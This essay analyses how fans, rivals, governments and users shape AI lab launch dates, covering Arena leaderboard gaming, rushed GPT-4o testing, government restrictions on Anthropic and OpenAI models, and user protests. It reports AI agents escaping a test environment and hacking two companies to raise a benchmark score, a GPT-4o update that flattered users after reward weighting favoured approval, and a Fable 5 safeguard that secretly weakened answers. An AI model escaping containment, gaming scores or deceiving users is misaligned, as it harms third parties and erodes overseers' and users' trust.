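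Ox Alpha probably falls outside the California law anyway, because that law covers only models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. A common estimate is six operations per active parameter per token of training data. With 18 billion active parameters and 30 trillion tokens, that comes to about 3 × 10²⁴, or 3% of the threshold. Later training would add to this, but is unlikely to increase it the roughly thirtyfold needed to reach the threshold.

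### Publishing the best of many scores

A lab could test many versions of a model privately on Arena and publish only one score. In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) investigated how this affected the rankings. Several of them worked for Cohere, a lab whose models compete on Arena. The team began the study after noticing that Arena seemed to show Cohere's open-weight model to voters unusually rarely.

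"The Leaderboard Illusion" combines records of about 2 million Chatbot Arena votes on 243 models from 42 providers, covering January 2024 to April 2025. To identify unannounced models, it also uses random Arena contests collected from January to March 2025. Meta had 27 private versions on the main site in March, just before it released its Llama 4 models. Google had 10 over the three months, and academic labs had none. Meta had another 16 on Arena's separate leaderboard for images.

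Publishing only the best of several scores inflates a model's rating. Suppose a model's true rating, the one it would earn if Arena collected unlimited votes, is 1200, but limited voting gives each score a random error with a standard deviation of 10 points. A lab that submits one copy will score 1200 on average. If it submits 27 identical copies, the highest score will average about 1220, so the lab can usually beat a rival that submits one copy of a model whose true rating is 1210.

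In practice the versions differ, and picking the best one also finds a version that voters really do prefer. The last two columns assume that the versions' true ratings vary by 15 points around 1200:

| Versions tested | Best score if all are identical | Best score if they differ | True rating of that version |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 1200 | 1200 | 1200 |
| 2 | 1206 | 1210 | 1207 |
| 10 | 1215 | 1228 | 1219 |
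| 27 | 1220 | 1236 | 1225 |

Testing 27 differing versions instead of one raises the published score by 36 points. About 25 of those points come from choosing a better model, and 11 come from luck.

Singh and colleagues tried this on the real Arena by submitting two identical copies of a small Cohere model, without telling Arena they were identical. One scored 1069 and the other 1052, with four other models between them. Under the example's assumptions, luck would produce a gap of at least 17 points about a quarter of the time. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1097 and 1059, with nine models between them.

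There is good evidence for the direction of the effect, but not for its size. The paper reports that testing 10 versions adds about 100 points in a simulation, but elsewhere that testing 20 adds about 50. Singh and colleagues also couldn't see the scores of Meta's private versions, so they can't tell how much the practice helped Llama 4.

LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* argues that the bias disappears quickly as new votes come in, which is true of the part due to luck. In the example, if Arena averaged in as many new votes as it already had, the 11 points would fall to about 5, and with nine times as many they would fall to about 1. But enthusiasts and journalists react to the score on launch day, when it is least reliable. The other 25 points would remain, because the lab has found the version voters like best. The Decoder quotes Arena's organizers defending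 this as "a positive thing", since it helps labs build what people prefer.

Singh and colleagues wanted LMArena to publish every score and limit how many versions a lab could test at once, perhaps to three. LMArena instead planned to state openly that all providers could test several versions. This is fairer to small labs, but it still rewards labs with the resources to test the most versions.

The effort labs put into these rankings is some of the best evidence that they care about the judgment of people who try models out of curiosity. A Google model took first place on Arena on November 14, 2024, an OpenAI model replaced it on the 20th, and another Google model took the lead on the 21st. Singh and colleagues doubt that one company could reach first place twice so quickly without testing several versions in parallel. But the press and the AI industry also follow Arena closely, so the labs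 may have wanted to impress investors and customers more than the voters.

### Llama 4 and Arena's new rules

In early April 2025, Meta's Llama 4 Maverick reached second place on Arena. *Researchers Say the Most Popular Tool for Grading AIs Unfairly Favors Meta* reports that users were confused because they found it worse than some lower-ranked models. The likely explanation was that Meta had entered a version "optimized for conversationality", which differed slightly from the one people could use.

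Arena responded by publishing more than 2,000 of the contests and adding the public version of Maverick. In a statement quoted by Willison (2025), it said that Meta should have made it clearer that the model was customized "to optimize for human preference", and it promised to change its rules. Enthusiasts' votes had given Meta a reason to enter a special version, but enthusiasts also noticed that the score didn't match the released model. They could check the claim against the model itself, which a customer who hears a rumour about a future model can't do.

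Arena's (2026) rules, published on 30 April, require a lab to confirm in writing that the model it tests before release is identical to the one it intends to release. If Arena finds a difference, it removes the model until it can retest it. Another version of the policy also requires the lab to give Arena access to the model for at least 30 days.

The same rules also put some pressure on launch dates. Once Arena publishes a score for an unreleased model, the lab has two weeks to make the model publicly available, or Arena removes it from the leaderboard until it can test the public version. If a lab finds a safety problem in the second week, fixing it might take longer than the deadline allows, and changing the model would require a new test. The lab would then temporarily lose its ranking because it had been careful.

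The penalty is probably too small to make a lab ship a model it considers dangerous. A lab can also avoid the deadline by waiting until launch to publish the score. But the rule does create the kind of public date that is a concern in the theory of announcements. Its purpose is to keep the leaderboard honest, because without it labs could collect praise for models they never release.

### Whether votes favour pleasing answers

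Private tests also give labs a large supply of voters' prompts. Singh and colleagues estimate that OpenAI received 20.4% of all Arena data and Google 19.2%, while 83 open-weight models together received 29.7%. Arena showed the most heavily used Google and OpenAI models in up to 34% of a day's contests, compared with 3.3% for the startup Reka. A lab that serves its own model sees every prompt the model receives, but one whose model runs on another company's servers may get only a fifth of them.

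Old Arena prompts are useful to labs because some of them recur. Of the prompts Cohere received in December 2024, 7.3% appeared again word for word in January.

To see how much the data could help, the researchers trained three copies of a Cohere model in the same way, except for the share of training examples that came from Arena. They then compared the copies' answers to 500 Arena questions with those of Meta's Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. GPT-4o chose the winners in place of human voters:

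| Share of Arena data in training | Wins against the Llama model | Score on MMLU, a general knowledge test |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0% | 23.5% | 66.5% |
| 30% | 42.7% | 64.4% |
| 70% | 49.9% | 65.9% |

The win rate more than doubled, while the knowledge score fell slightly. So a lab can climb the leaderboard without increasing its model's knowledge. Models trained on Arena data may simply have learned to handle the kinds of request that Arena users make, which a multiple-choice test wouldn't measure. The experiment therefore doesn't establish that the answers became more flattering or less honest.

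Voting could plausibly lead labs to favor pleasing answers over accurate ones. Suppose one model is wrong on 20% of questions and a friendlier one on 30%, their mistakes are unrelated, and voters choose the friendlier model 60% of the time when they see no difference in accuracy. Even if voters catch every mistake and always choose the correct answer when only one is correct, the friendlier model wins 51% of the votes. If they can tell which answer is correct only a quarter of the time, it wins 58%. A lab that tuned its models purely for votes would then choose the friendlier, less accurate model.

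Whether this has happened to the models people use is a separate question. Meta did not release the version of Maverick it tuned for conversation, so the tuning distorted the score more than the product. Arena's new rules require the tested and released versions to match, so a lab that wants a high score now has to release the crowd-pleasing version.

The pull should be weaker on OpenRouter, where much of the traffic comes from coding tools, because programmers can find out fairly quickly whether code runs, regardless of how politely the model presents it. Hunter Alpha had processed more than 160 billion tokens within days, many of them from software development tools and automated agents.

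## What set the launch dates in known cases

Arena's two-week limit is public, but labs choose most launch dates in private. Outsiders learn how a date was chosen only if employees talk to reporters, executives answer questions or a government intervenes. At least one of these happened with GPT-4o, OpenAI's open-weight models, GPT-5.2, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6. Enthusiasts were impatient for most of these releases, so if fans set launch dates, these accounts should show some evidence of it.

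### GPT-4o's week of testing

OpenAI launched GPT-4o on 13 May 2024. The launch was the company's first big chance to use its new preparedness framework, a set of tests for catastrophic risks such as help with making bioweapons. In a Washington Post article reprinted in the Sun Journal, three anonymous people said that some of the safety team had felt pressured to speed through these tests to meet a date set by OpenAI's leaders. "We basically failed at the process," one of them said. OpenAI invited staff to a launch party before the testing began, and the testers then fitted the evaluations into one week, over complaints from employees.

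A member of the preparedness team, also anonymous, gave a calmer account. He said he saw in April that time would be short and agreed a fallback plan with Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, and other leaders. If the tests found anything alarming, OpenAI would launch an earlier version of GPT-4o that the team had already tested. The team did dry runs, booked human evaluators in several cities and warned the company's Safety Advisory Group that it would have little time to study the results. He thought a week had been enough to complete the tests but admitted that the timing was "squeezed", and said the team concluded afterwards, "Let's not do it again." An OpenAI spokesperson denied that the company had cut corners and said it would allow more time in future.

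The fallback plan makes the episode look less reckless than the party alone suggests, because a bad result needn't have led to a dangerous launch. It also shows that OpenAI was prepared to replace the model rather than move the date. Employees expected GPT-4o to pass its tests, and a lab that thinks failure is very unlikely will ship quickly whether or not its fans are impatient. The short testing period is therefore weak evidence that fans put pressure on OpenAI.

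Google opened I/O, its annual developer conference, on 14 May, the day after OpenAI's launch. Google announces the date of I/O months ahead, so OpenAI could easily have planned to launch first. The Washington Post's sources mentioned neither I/O nor fans, but a rival's conference would explain why OpenAI held so firmly to its date. People who had been waiting for a successor to GPT-4 since March 2023 would have been about as pleased with a launch in early June, but by then it would have done much less to upstage Google.

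Two former employees blamed the company's priorities, though neither said whom its products were meant to impress. Jan Leike, who had co-led a safety team, resigned days after the launch and wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". William Saunders, a research engineer who had left in February, described a pattern of rushed safety work "in service of meeting the shipping date".

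The Decoder's *OpenAI reportedly "squeezed" through safety testing for GPT-4 Omni* reports that OpenAI delayed GPT-4o's voice features until the fall because safety tests were continuing, after confusing announcements had led many users to expect them immediately. Some users asked on Reddit where the features were, perhaps unaware of the safety delay, but OpenAI kept to the later date.

### Two delays to an open-weight model

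Enthusiasts had a more direct say in OpenAI's return to open weights. The company had published no open language model since GPT-2 in 2019. In early 2025, a Reddit user asked Altman about releasing weights during a question-and-answer session. Willison (2025) quotes Altman's reply that OpenAI had been "on the wrong side of history". Altman added that not everyone at the company agreed and that releasing weights wasn't the top priority. DeepSeek had just released its open-weight model R1, and The Decoder's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman all but announces return to open source* (2025) describes the change in position as a concession to competition.

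On 18 February Altman polled his followers on X, asking them to choose between a model about as good as o3-mini, one of OpenAI's small reasoning models, and the best model that could run on a phone. The o3-mini option was ahead with about 12 hours left in the poll. At the end of March he announced that an open-weight model would come out "in the coming months". OpenAI posted a comment form, *Open model feedback*, and planned meetings with developers in San Francisco, Europe and the Asia-Pacific region, according to Reuters' *OpenAI plans to release open-weight language model in coming months*.

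OpenAI eventually released two models. The larger, gpt-oss-120b, beat o3-mini on the company's main tests, and the smaller needs 16 gigabytes of memory, so it suits a laptop better than a phone. This was roughly what the poll's voters had chosen. But Altman had written both options, so OpenAI may have been content with either result.

OpenAI consulted people about what to build, but it changed the release date twice without asking anyone. It had planned to release the model in June, but Altman postponed it, citing "something unexpected and quite amazing", as Tech.co's *OpenAI Delays Open-Weight AI Model for ‘Something Amazing’* (2025) reports. On 11 July, with the launch due the following week, he postponed it again to "run additional safety tests and review high-risk areas" and gave no new date. Aidan Clark, a research leader at OpenAI, explained, "This one can't be deprecated", meaning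 withdrawn, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI delays release of open-weight model indefinitely over safety concerns* (2025).

Many enthusiasts didn't believe OpenAI's safety explanation for delaying its open-weight model. In martinald (2025), *OpenAI delays launch of open-weight model*, a thread on the programmers' forum Hacker News, few people complained about the wait. Several pointed out that the Chinese lab Moonshot AI had released Kimi K2, a strong open-weight model, on the same day, and guessed that OpenAI's model was worse. One wrote that no serious engineer would give safety as the reason, since users can strip out a model's safety training. Another suspected that OpenAI wanted to avoid launching close to xAI's new Grok 4, instead of "the usual trick of releasing right around when google does". That comment is evidence that OpenAI had a reputation for timing releases around Google's,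 but it doesn't establish OpenAI's motives in this case or in May 2024.

Gizmodo (2025) found no confirmation that Kimi K2 had caused the delay. It quoted a post by Yuchen Jin, who had heard that OpenAI's model was much smaller than Kimi K2 and very good. He had also heard that the company found "a big issue just before release", but wouldn't say what it was. It could have been a safety problem, in which case what Jin heard and the official explanation were both true.

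Readers of a phone news site were much more sympathetic. When PhoneArena's *ChatGPT creator's next big thing is stuck in limbo* asked whether AI companies should delay launches to focus on safety, 75% chose "Yes, better safe than sorry" and 10% said delays hurt progress. The article argued for the delay, which probably raised the 75% figure, and "better safe than sorry" is easy to agree with. Still, the poll suggests that not everyone waiting was as suspicious as the programmers on Hacker News.

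OpenAI released the models on 5 August, about three weeks after the second planned date. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) describes a test suited to an open release. OpenAI acted as an attacker and retrained the larger model to be as dangerous as it could in biology and chemistry, and in hacking. The Safety Advisory Group concluded that even these versions fell short of the level OpenAI calls "High". On most of the biology tests, at least one existing open model came close to matching the retrained one.

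The tests make the safety explanation more credible than the Hacker News commenters thought, although they don't establish what OpenAI did in the extra three weeks. The delay also fits the earlier formula, in which a lab waits if *pL* is greater than *c* + *g*. Publishing weights raises *L*, the loss from a failure, because the lab can't undo the release. OpenAI compressed its testing of GPT-4o, which it could switch off, but missed two target dates for the open-weight model. Fans were eager for both models, so their eagerness can't explain the difference.

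Once the models were out, the delay mattered little. VentureBeat reported that AI developers and power users were almost evenly split on them. Critics complained that the models knew too little about the world and wrote badly. On a test of how often models comply with sensitive requests, gpt-oss-120b scored under 40%, near the bottom among open models. Some users guessed that OpenAI had trained it mostly on AI-written text to avoid safety problems, and that this had made it worse. The blogger thezvi objected to the release itself, writing in *OpenAI's GPT-OSS Is Already Old News* that OpenAI had "caved under various pressures" by publishing weights. Open-model enthusiasts were presumably one of those pressures, and DeepSeek was another.

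### Whether OpenAI rushed GPT-5.2

Google released Gemini 3 Pro in November 2025. Altman responded by declaring a "code red", postponing several projects and moving staff and computing power to ChatGPT. OpenAI released GPT-5.2 on 11 December, less than a month after GPT-5.1, and the timing suggested that the company may have rushed the release.

Fidji Simo said the code red had helped with the release but was "not the reason it is coming out this week in particular", Kahn (2025) reports in *OpenAI aims to silence concerns it is falling behind*. She added that OpenAI had been building the model for many months. Executives said business customers had been testing it for several weeks, and Kahn infers from this that OpenAI finished it before the code red.

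If so, OpenAI didn't build GPT-5.2 in a panic, but it could still have brought the launch forward. A lab can finish a model in November, plan to refine it until January, and decide in December to release it first and refine it later. The customers may also have been testing an earlier version. Simo's denial deserves some weight, but she had a reason to deny a rush even if there was one, since admitting it would have confirmed that Google had rattled the company. A launch plan dated before Gemini 3 would settle the question. The suspiciously well-timed bets on GPT-5.2 don't help, because they show at most that someone knew the date a few days ahead.

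OpenAI more likely aimed GPT-5.2 at business customers than at fans. The early testers included Shopify, Zoom and the legal software company Harvey. OpenAI advertised that the model matched or beat human professionals on 70.9% of a set of work tasks, compared with 53.3% for Gemini 3 Pro and 59.6% for Claude Opus 4.5. Kahn notes that Anthropic had by some measures overtaken OpenAI in sales to businesses, largely because of coding.

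The Information had already published the model's internal codename, Garlic. The day before the launch, Altman posted a teaser for enthusiasts, a video of himself cooking with a lot of garlic. The release date had almost certainly been set by then.

### When the government decided

In June 2026 the US government twice stopped a lab from selling a new model as it wished. Anthropic had first offered Mythos to a select group of organizations. It then gave the general public access to Fable 5, which had the same underlying abilities but more safeguards. Burns's *US export control directive forces Anthropic to disable Fable 5* reports that three days after that launch, the Commerce Department barred Anthropic from giving any foreign national access to Fable 5 or Mythos 5. The order also applied to foreign nationals inside the United States, including Anthropic employees, and the company switched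 both models off for everyone.

Kahn (2026) reports in *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* that officials told Anthropic the government had learned of a way to bypass the safeguards that kept Fable's users from Mythos's hacking abilities. Anthropic replied that the method worked in only one narrow case and that OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which remained on sale, could provide similar help. It argued that applying the same standard to everyone would "essentially halt all new model deployments".

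This left a lab known for caution pressing for speed. The administration had earlier asked Anthropic to withdraw Fable voluntarily and Amodei had resisted, according to a Politico report cited in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026). Anthropic had many reasons to resist besides its fans. It had just filed to go public after a funding round that valued it at $965 billion, and investors would not like a company whose best product the government could turn off. Fable came back after Anthropic promised to let federal authorities test future models before release and to work with Amazon, Microsoft and Google on a common scale for rating ways around safeguards.

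OpenAI's turn came while Fable was still offline. Two White House offices asked it to limit GPT-5.6 to a small group of approved partners, which Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) calls the first request of its kind before a launch. The two stories overlapped:

| Date in 2026 | Anthropic | OpenAI |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 12 June | Commerce Department issues its order; Anthropic disables Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | |
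| 24 June | | Altman tells staff that GPT-5.6 will start as a limited preview |
| 26 June | Government lets about 100 companies and agencies use Mythos 5 | Preview opens to about 20 organizations |
| 30 June | Anthropic announces that the government has relaxed the controls; Fable 5 returns by the next day | |
| 7 July | | Government clears GPT-5.6 for general release |
| 9 July | | OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 to everyone |

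Altman told staff that the government was approving access "customer by customer", according to Quartz (2026). Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI described its cooperation as voluntary, in contrast to Anthropic's position. OpenAI called the preview the quickest route to a wide release, but wrote that such a process shouldn't become the "long-term default". *OpenAI Has New AI Models. Here’s Why You Can’t Use Them* quotes its complaint that the arrangement "keeps the best tools from users, developers, enterprises" and others, and cites a person familiar with the company's thinking who said OpenAI was unhappy. OpenAI launched the model two days after Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on OpenAI's GPT 5.6* (2026) reported the clearance, so the model was probably ready by then.

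Government officials clearly set the date in both cases. The labs, their customers and their fans all wanted the models on general sale, but they waited until officials agreed. This doesn't show that fans are powerless when the lab can choose the date, because a government that can ban a product will outweigh almost anyone, including groups that do influence labs, such as shareholders.

The two interruptions could still help fill the gap in research on how enthusiasts react to delays, because neither lab chose the timing and the models may have changed little while people waited. Researchers could compare posts about Fable 5 from before, during and after its absence with posts about Claude Opus 4.8, which stayed online. They would learn how much people resent waiting, but probably less about whether people blame the lab, because here people could blame the government.

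Some observers thought Anthropic had brought the order on itself by advertising how dangerous Mythos was. Peter Girnus, a cybersecurity researcher, wrote on X that if a company keeps describing its product as a munition, "eventually a government takes you at your word". In the two-audience model, this would be the regulatory downside of a warning. However, officials cited the way around Fable's safeguards as their reason, and they might have acted on that even if Anthropic had launched the model quietly.

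### Lab employees ask for a way to slow down

On 21 July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its AI agents had escaped a locked test environment and hacked at least two companies, Hugging Face and Modal Labs, to get a better score on a cybersecurity test. Altman said the incident had forced OpenAI to pause training, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). A week later, employees of the leading labs published a statement, "Pacing the Frontier". It didn't yet ask anyone to slow down, but it asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for slowing AI development in case they were ever needed.

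The blogger thezvi reproduces the letter in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* and counts 1,224 signers on the following day, including Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. The signers write that labs don't slow down by themselves because each company and country "is under intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow that ...". The letter doesn't mention fans, and neither do the comments that signers added about incentives. For example, Jason Wolfe of OpenAI wrote that competitive pressure rewards whoever will "move fastest and accept the most risk".

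This document is among the closest things to a joint insider account of why labs hurry, but its signers made up only about 10% of Anthropic's staff, 3% of OpenAI's and 2% of Google DeepMind's, by one rough count that used LinkedIn figures. They were also writing to a government. Laws and treaties can address competition between companies and countries but can't do much about impatient Reddit users, so the signers had no reason to mention those users.

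Axios describes the labs' position as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by racing whatever the other does, although both would prefer that neither raced. Geoffrey Irving, an AI safety researcher, disagrees. In thezvi, *The Pacing of the Frontier*, he argues that the situation is now dangerous enough for a lab to gain by stopping alone, and that one lab's stopping would make it easier for others to stop. The disagreement depends mainly on how much danger a lab thinks it faces. OpenAI's pause after the Hugging Face breach gives Irving some support. But the company still meant to release its next model, Astra, soon, so a lab can pause training without changing the release dates its fans are watching for.

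Some signers clearly had enthusiasts in mind. An OpenAI employee who posts as viemccoy wrote that signing "won't sit right with everyone, particularly my accelerationist followers", and promised to fight against a permanent pause. This is direct evidence that someone inside a lab felt pressure from enthusiasts but signed anyway. Another signer, known on X as roon, had signed under a real name, but the organizers "decided it's cooler if I'm roon". They evidently thought that a name well known among enthusiasts would help the case for caution.

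Enthusiasts disagreed about the letter. One X user, Augmented Fifth, compared the public to children who have already seen their presents under the tree, and said they would react badly to "Let's wait until February." Others accused the signers of wanting profit or an international tyranny. A user called Nick thought the two camps overlapped, because many opponents wanted better chatbots and doctors, and many supporters wanted those too but expected something much stranger to arrive soon after. thezvi supports the letter and chose which posts to quote, so they don't indicate how common each view was.

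Company leaders were also divided. The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI* reports that on the day Meta's chief scientist signed, Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, said that rival labs' talk was "overwhelmingly filled with doom". Anyone who wanted faster AI could therefore find a sympathetic lab. Fans' preferences and competition might reinforce each other in this way, because a lab that slowed down could lose admirers as well as customers to one that hadn't.

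### Subscribers sue over a slowdown

On 12 September 2026, Amodei published an essay urging the industry to cooperate on slowing AI progress in favour of safety. Altman, Elon Musk of SpaceXAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind publicly agreed the same day. Six days later, four paying subscribers to ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini sued the four companies in federal court in California, seeking to represent paying subscribers across the country.

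The plaintiffs say the exchange amounted to an illegal agreement among competitors. They argue that a subscription is worth less if the main rivals agree to improve their products more slowly than they otherwise would. According to an Associated Press report, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (Huamani, 2026), the complaint traces the coordination back to the July letter. These are allegations, and four public statements of support do not obviously amount to an agreement.

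The plaintiffs accept that each company may slow down on its own for safety, so the suit is less like enthusiasts punishing caution than it first appears. They object to what they call the "shortcut" of slowing down together. They don't oppose regulation, or a request by the labs for an antitrust exemption, according to Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026). Their lead lawyer, Nick Rowley, warned that AI "could kill us all" if private deals between companies governed its safety, a warning few accelerationists would give.

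The suit could still make caution harder, because a win for the subscribers would leave labs less room to slow down together, whatever the mood on the forums. A lab that slows down alone risks losing business to its rivals, but getting them to agree to slow down first risks a lawsuit. Amodei had anticipated this problem and asked the government for a narrow waiver covering some safety conversations. Altman answered that OpenAI didn't need to wait for one.

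### Telling fans apart from rivals

Launch dates can help separate pressure from fans from pressure from rivals, because a rival's event falls on a particular day while fans' impatience builds over months. If fans influence launch dates, labs should hurry releases during long gaps when forum users are impatient and no competitor is about to release anything. The 14 months between GPT-4 and GPT-4o should have been such a period, since posts about OpenAI's models kept getting more negative. But OpenAI released GPT-4o the day before Google's conference. OpenAI may not have had a suitable model sooner, and one launch can't establish a pattern.

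Comparing a popular chatbot with a business product that the forums ignore would provide weaker evidence of enthusiasts' influence. If a lab shortened only the chatbot's tests when a competitor was close, the chatbot's public audience would probably be part of the reason, but that audience includes journalists, investors and millions of ordinary users as well as enthusiasts.

What a lab drops to meet a launch date may also indicate which audience it has in mind. A lab launching for business buyers should prioritize reliability and the features they pay for. A lab launching for a wider audience might give a spectacular demonstration before the product is ready, which is roughly what OpenAI did with GPT-4o's voice features. This is better evidence that a public audience influenced OpenAI, but it concerns how the company presented the launch. It doesn't explain the date, because OpenAI could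 have given the same demonstration three weeks later.

In the accounts of these launches, nobody inside a lab says that fans were the reason for the date, which would be the most direct evidence. The people who criticized GPT-4o's testing blamed leaders and products, Simo talked about priorities and months of work, and the signers of the pacing letter blamed competition. The nearest to an exception is Altman's answer on Reddit about open weights, which was about whether to release a model, not when.

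This silence makes it less likely that fans affect launch dates, but it falls far short of ruling that out. Suppose it is equally likely at the outset that fans do or don't affect launch dates, and that if they do, each insider account has a 20% chance of mentioning it. Three independent accounts would then all leave fans out about half the time (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 51%), so the probability that fans matter should fall from 50% to about 34%. The 20% is a guess and could be too high, because an employee who hears only that the launch has to be in May may not know whether the boss was thinking about Google, sales or an angry thread on Reddit.

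Internal messages would be better evidence than interviews, because people wrote them before anyone asked them to explain themselves. A lawsuit can force a company to hand over such messages. The subscribers' case might produce some if it reaches discovery, but their lawyers will be looking for evidence that the labs agreed to slow down. A case about harm from a product would be more likely to produce messages about why a lab sped up, because the plaintiffs would want to know who chose the launch date and what the testers had asked for.

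## User protests that changed a lab's decision

Labs usually explain a reversal because users need to know what has changed, though they seldom say how they chose a launch date. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update that had made GPT-4o flatter people. In August, it removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT and restored it within days, then retired it permanently in February 2026. In June 2026, Anthropic disclosed that Claude Fable 5 would secretly give weaker help with some AI development. After protests, the company made that safeguard visible.

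| Decision | Time until the lab reversed it | What changed | What the lab kept |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Flattering GPT-4o update | 3 days after full release | OpenAI restored the earlier version and promised stricter checks | User ratings as a guide to what to release |
| Removal of GPT-4o | A few days | Paying users got the model back for about six months | The plan to replace it |
| Fable 5's hidden safeguard | Under 2 days | Anthropic tells users when the safeguard acts | The restriction itself |

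### A flattering update that passed its tests

OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT‑4o on Friday 25 April 2025. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. The new version praised almost any idea and sometimes encouraged anger or impulsive decisions. *The User Is Always… a Genius!* recounts that ChatGPT wrote affirmations about hunger pangs when a user feigning an eating disorder asked for them. VentureBeat (2025) lists users, AI experts and former executives among the critics. Late on Sunday OpenAI changed the system prompt, the instructions the model receives before each conversation, and on Monday it began restoring the earlier version.

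*Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (OpenAI, 2025) explains what went wrong with the April update. In the last stage of training, OpenAI has a model write answers, scores them on several measures and adjusts the model towards the answers that score well. The update added a score based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. OpenAI thinks this and other changes, each of which had looked beneficial alone, together weakened the main score that had kept flattery in check.

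Suppose an honest answer gets 8 on the main score and 5 for user approval, while a flattering one gets 6 and 9. If one change gives approval a weight of 20%, the honest answer still scores higher overall, at 7.4 to 6.6. If a second change raises the weight to 40%, the flattering answer scores higher, at 7.2 to 6.8. A lab that tests each change separately, at 20%, would see no problem with either.

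The combined update did well on OpenAI's standard evaluations, but none of those the company used to approve releases measured flattery. OpenAI also ran an A/B test, giving the update to a small group of users and comparing their reactions with everyone else's. The users who tried it seemed to like it, but some of the company's expert testers thought the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. Despite these impressions, OpenAI "decided to launch the model due to the positive signals from the users".

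This is the clearest statement from inside a lab, among the known cases, that users' approval outweighed a reason for caution. But the approval came from a small sample of ordinary ChatGPT users, not from enthusiasts on Reddit or X. The people who complained in public wanted OpenAI to withdraw the update. One explanation for the difference is that a thumbs-up records only a user's first reaction, and flattery that is pleasant in a single answer becomes grating after a week, or after seeing screenshots of ChatGPT praising everyone else's ideas too.

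It's less clear how much the public complaints contributed to the reversal. OpenAI mentions two days of monitoring "early usage and internal signals, including user feedback" but doesn't say which mattered most. The update had done well on OpenAI's metrics only days earlier, so written complaints probably influenced the decision more than clicks did.

The reversal was also easy because the earlier version still existed and the new one violated OpenAI's own rules. Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at the company, told Fortune (2025) that the Model Spec, OpenAI's description of how its models should behave, had a section against sycophancy. The critics were asking OpenAI to follow its own stated policy, so its quick response is weak evidence of how it would respond to demands it disagreed with.

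### Bringing GPT-4o back, then retiring it

Just over three months later, OpenAI faced a protest from people who wanted GPT-4o back. The Decoder's *OpenAI is retiring GPT-4o and three other legacy models tomorrow* (2026) describes the model as known for its people-pleasing style, even without the April update. The two groups of protesters may have had very few members in common, but nobody seems to have compared them.

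OpenAI restored GPT-4o only for paying subscribers. OpenAI (2026) later credited "clear feedback from a subset of Plus and Pro users", who were on two of its paid plans. These users had said they needed more time to move work such as creative brainstorming to another model, and that they preferred GPT-4o's warmth. Free users had also lost the model but didn't get it back. Limiting access to subscribers kept down the cost of running an old model and protected the revenue OpenAI was most likely to lose.

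OpenAI wrote that the complaints also "directly shaped" the later models GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, which let users adjust how warm or enthusiastic ChatGPT sounds. In the same post it promised to reduce "unnecessary refusals and overly cautious or preachy responses". This gives some support to the claim that complaints make labs loosen safeguards, but OpenAI presented these refusals as mistakes, and it had also introduced a system to estimate which users were under 18. If Keeman and Keeman's small test is right that GPT-4o was worse than its successors at recognizing a crisis, restoring it put the people who had asked for it at greater risk.

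On 29 January 2026, OpenAI announced that it would retire GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February. It argued that its new models now had the improvements people had asked for and that only 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o each day. Fortune (2026) estimated that this could mean about 100,000 people, assuming 100 million daily users. If OpenAI meant 0.1% of weekly users, the number would be at least 500,000, even using the weekly figure from April 2025.

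The percentage also understates how popular GPT-4o was among people who could use it. Since August, only paying subscribers had been able to choose it in ChatGPT. If one user in twenty paid, 0.1% of all users would be 2% of those with access. That is still a small minority, but it is many more people than Wu found posting under #keep4o.

Users protested again, partly because they found GPT-5.2 cold by comparison, as Fortune reports. This time OpenAI kept to its date. The protesters were no less attached to the model than in August, so the strength of their feelings can't explain the different result. But OpenAI had now given 15 days' notice, had adapted the replacement, and had figures suggesting that few customers would leave. A lab that reacts mainly to lost subscriptions would behave this way, but so would one that thought it had dealt with the reasonable part of the complaint.

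Software developers kept access to GPT-4o after 13 February through the API, the service that lets other companies' programs use OpenAI's models. OpenAI gave ChatGPT users more warning than before but did not keep models available for longer. According to OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models*, the company removed GPT-5.1 from ChatGPT on 11 March, about four months after releasing it.

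### Fable 5's hidden safeguard

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026 with filters for requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and distillation (using one model's answers to train another). If a filter caught a request, the older Claude Opus 4.8 answered it and the user saw a notice. Anthropic described these filters in its launch post, and *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables* quotes the description. That article appeared in Interconnects, the newsletter of Nathan Lambert, a researcher who builds open models.

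That passage did not mention another safeguard, which Anthropic disclosed on page 13 of the 319-page system card. It covered requests for help with "frontier LLM development", the building of the most advanced language models, including the systems that train them and the chips they run on. Fable itself would still answer these requests, but Anthropic would alter the prompt or the model to make the answers less useful, without the user knowing. Anthropic has since replaced the system card passage, but *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know* (Willison, 2026) preserves the original, including an estimate that the safeguard would affect about 0.03% of traffic, concentrated in fewer than 0.1% of organizations.

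The two percentages imply a very uneven burden, because almost nobody outside the affected organizations would have encountered the safeguard. If those organizations sent an average amount of traffic, it would have weakened at least 30% of their requests. If they sent ten times the average, it would still have weakened at least 3%.

Willison had found the passage through a post by Jonathon Ready (2026), who runs a small travel app and had personally trained some of its AI components. Anthropic gave examples of frontier development but no clear boundary, and Ready pointed out that ordinary companies now do work that only AI labs did a few years ago. If Fable gave a bad answer about such work, a developer couldn't tell whether the model was confused, the problem was unsolvable or a hidden rule had applied.

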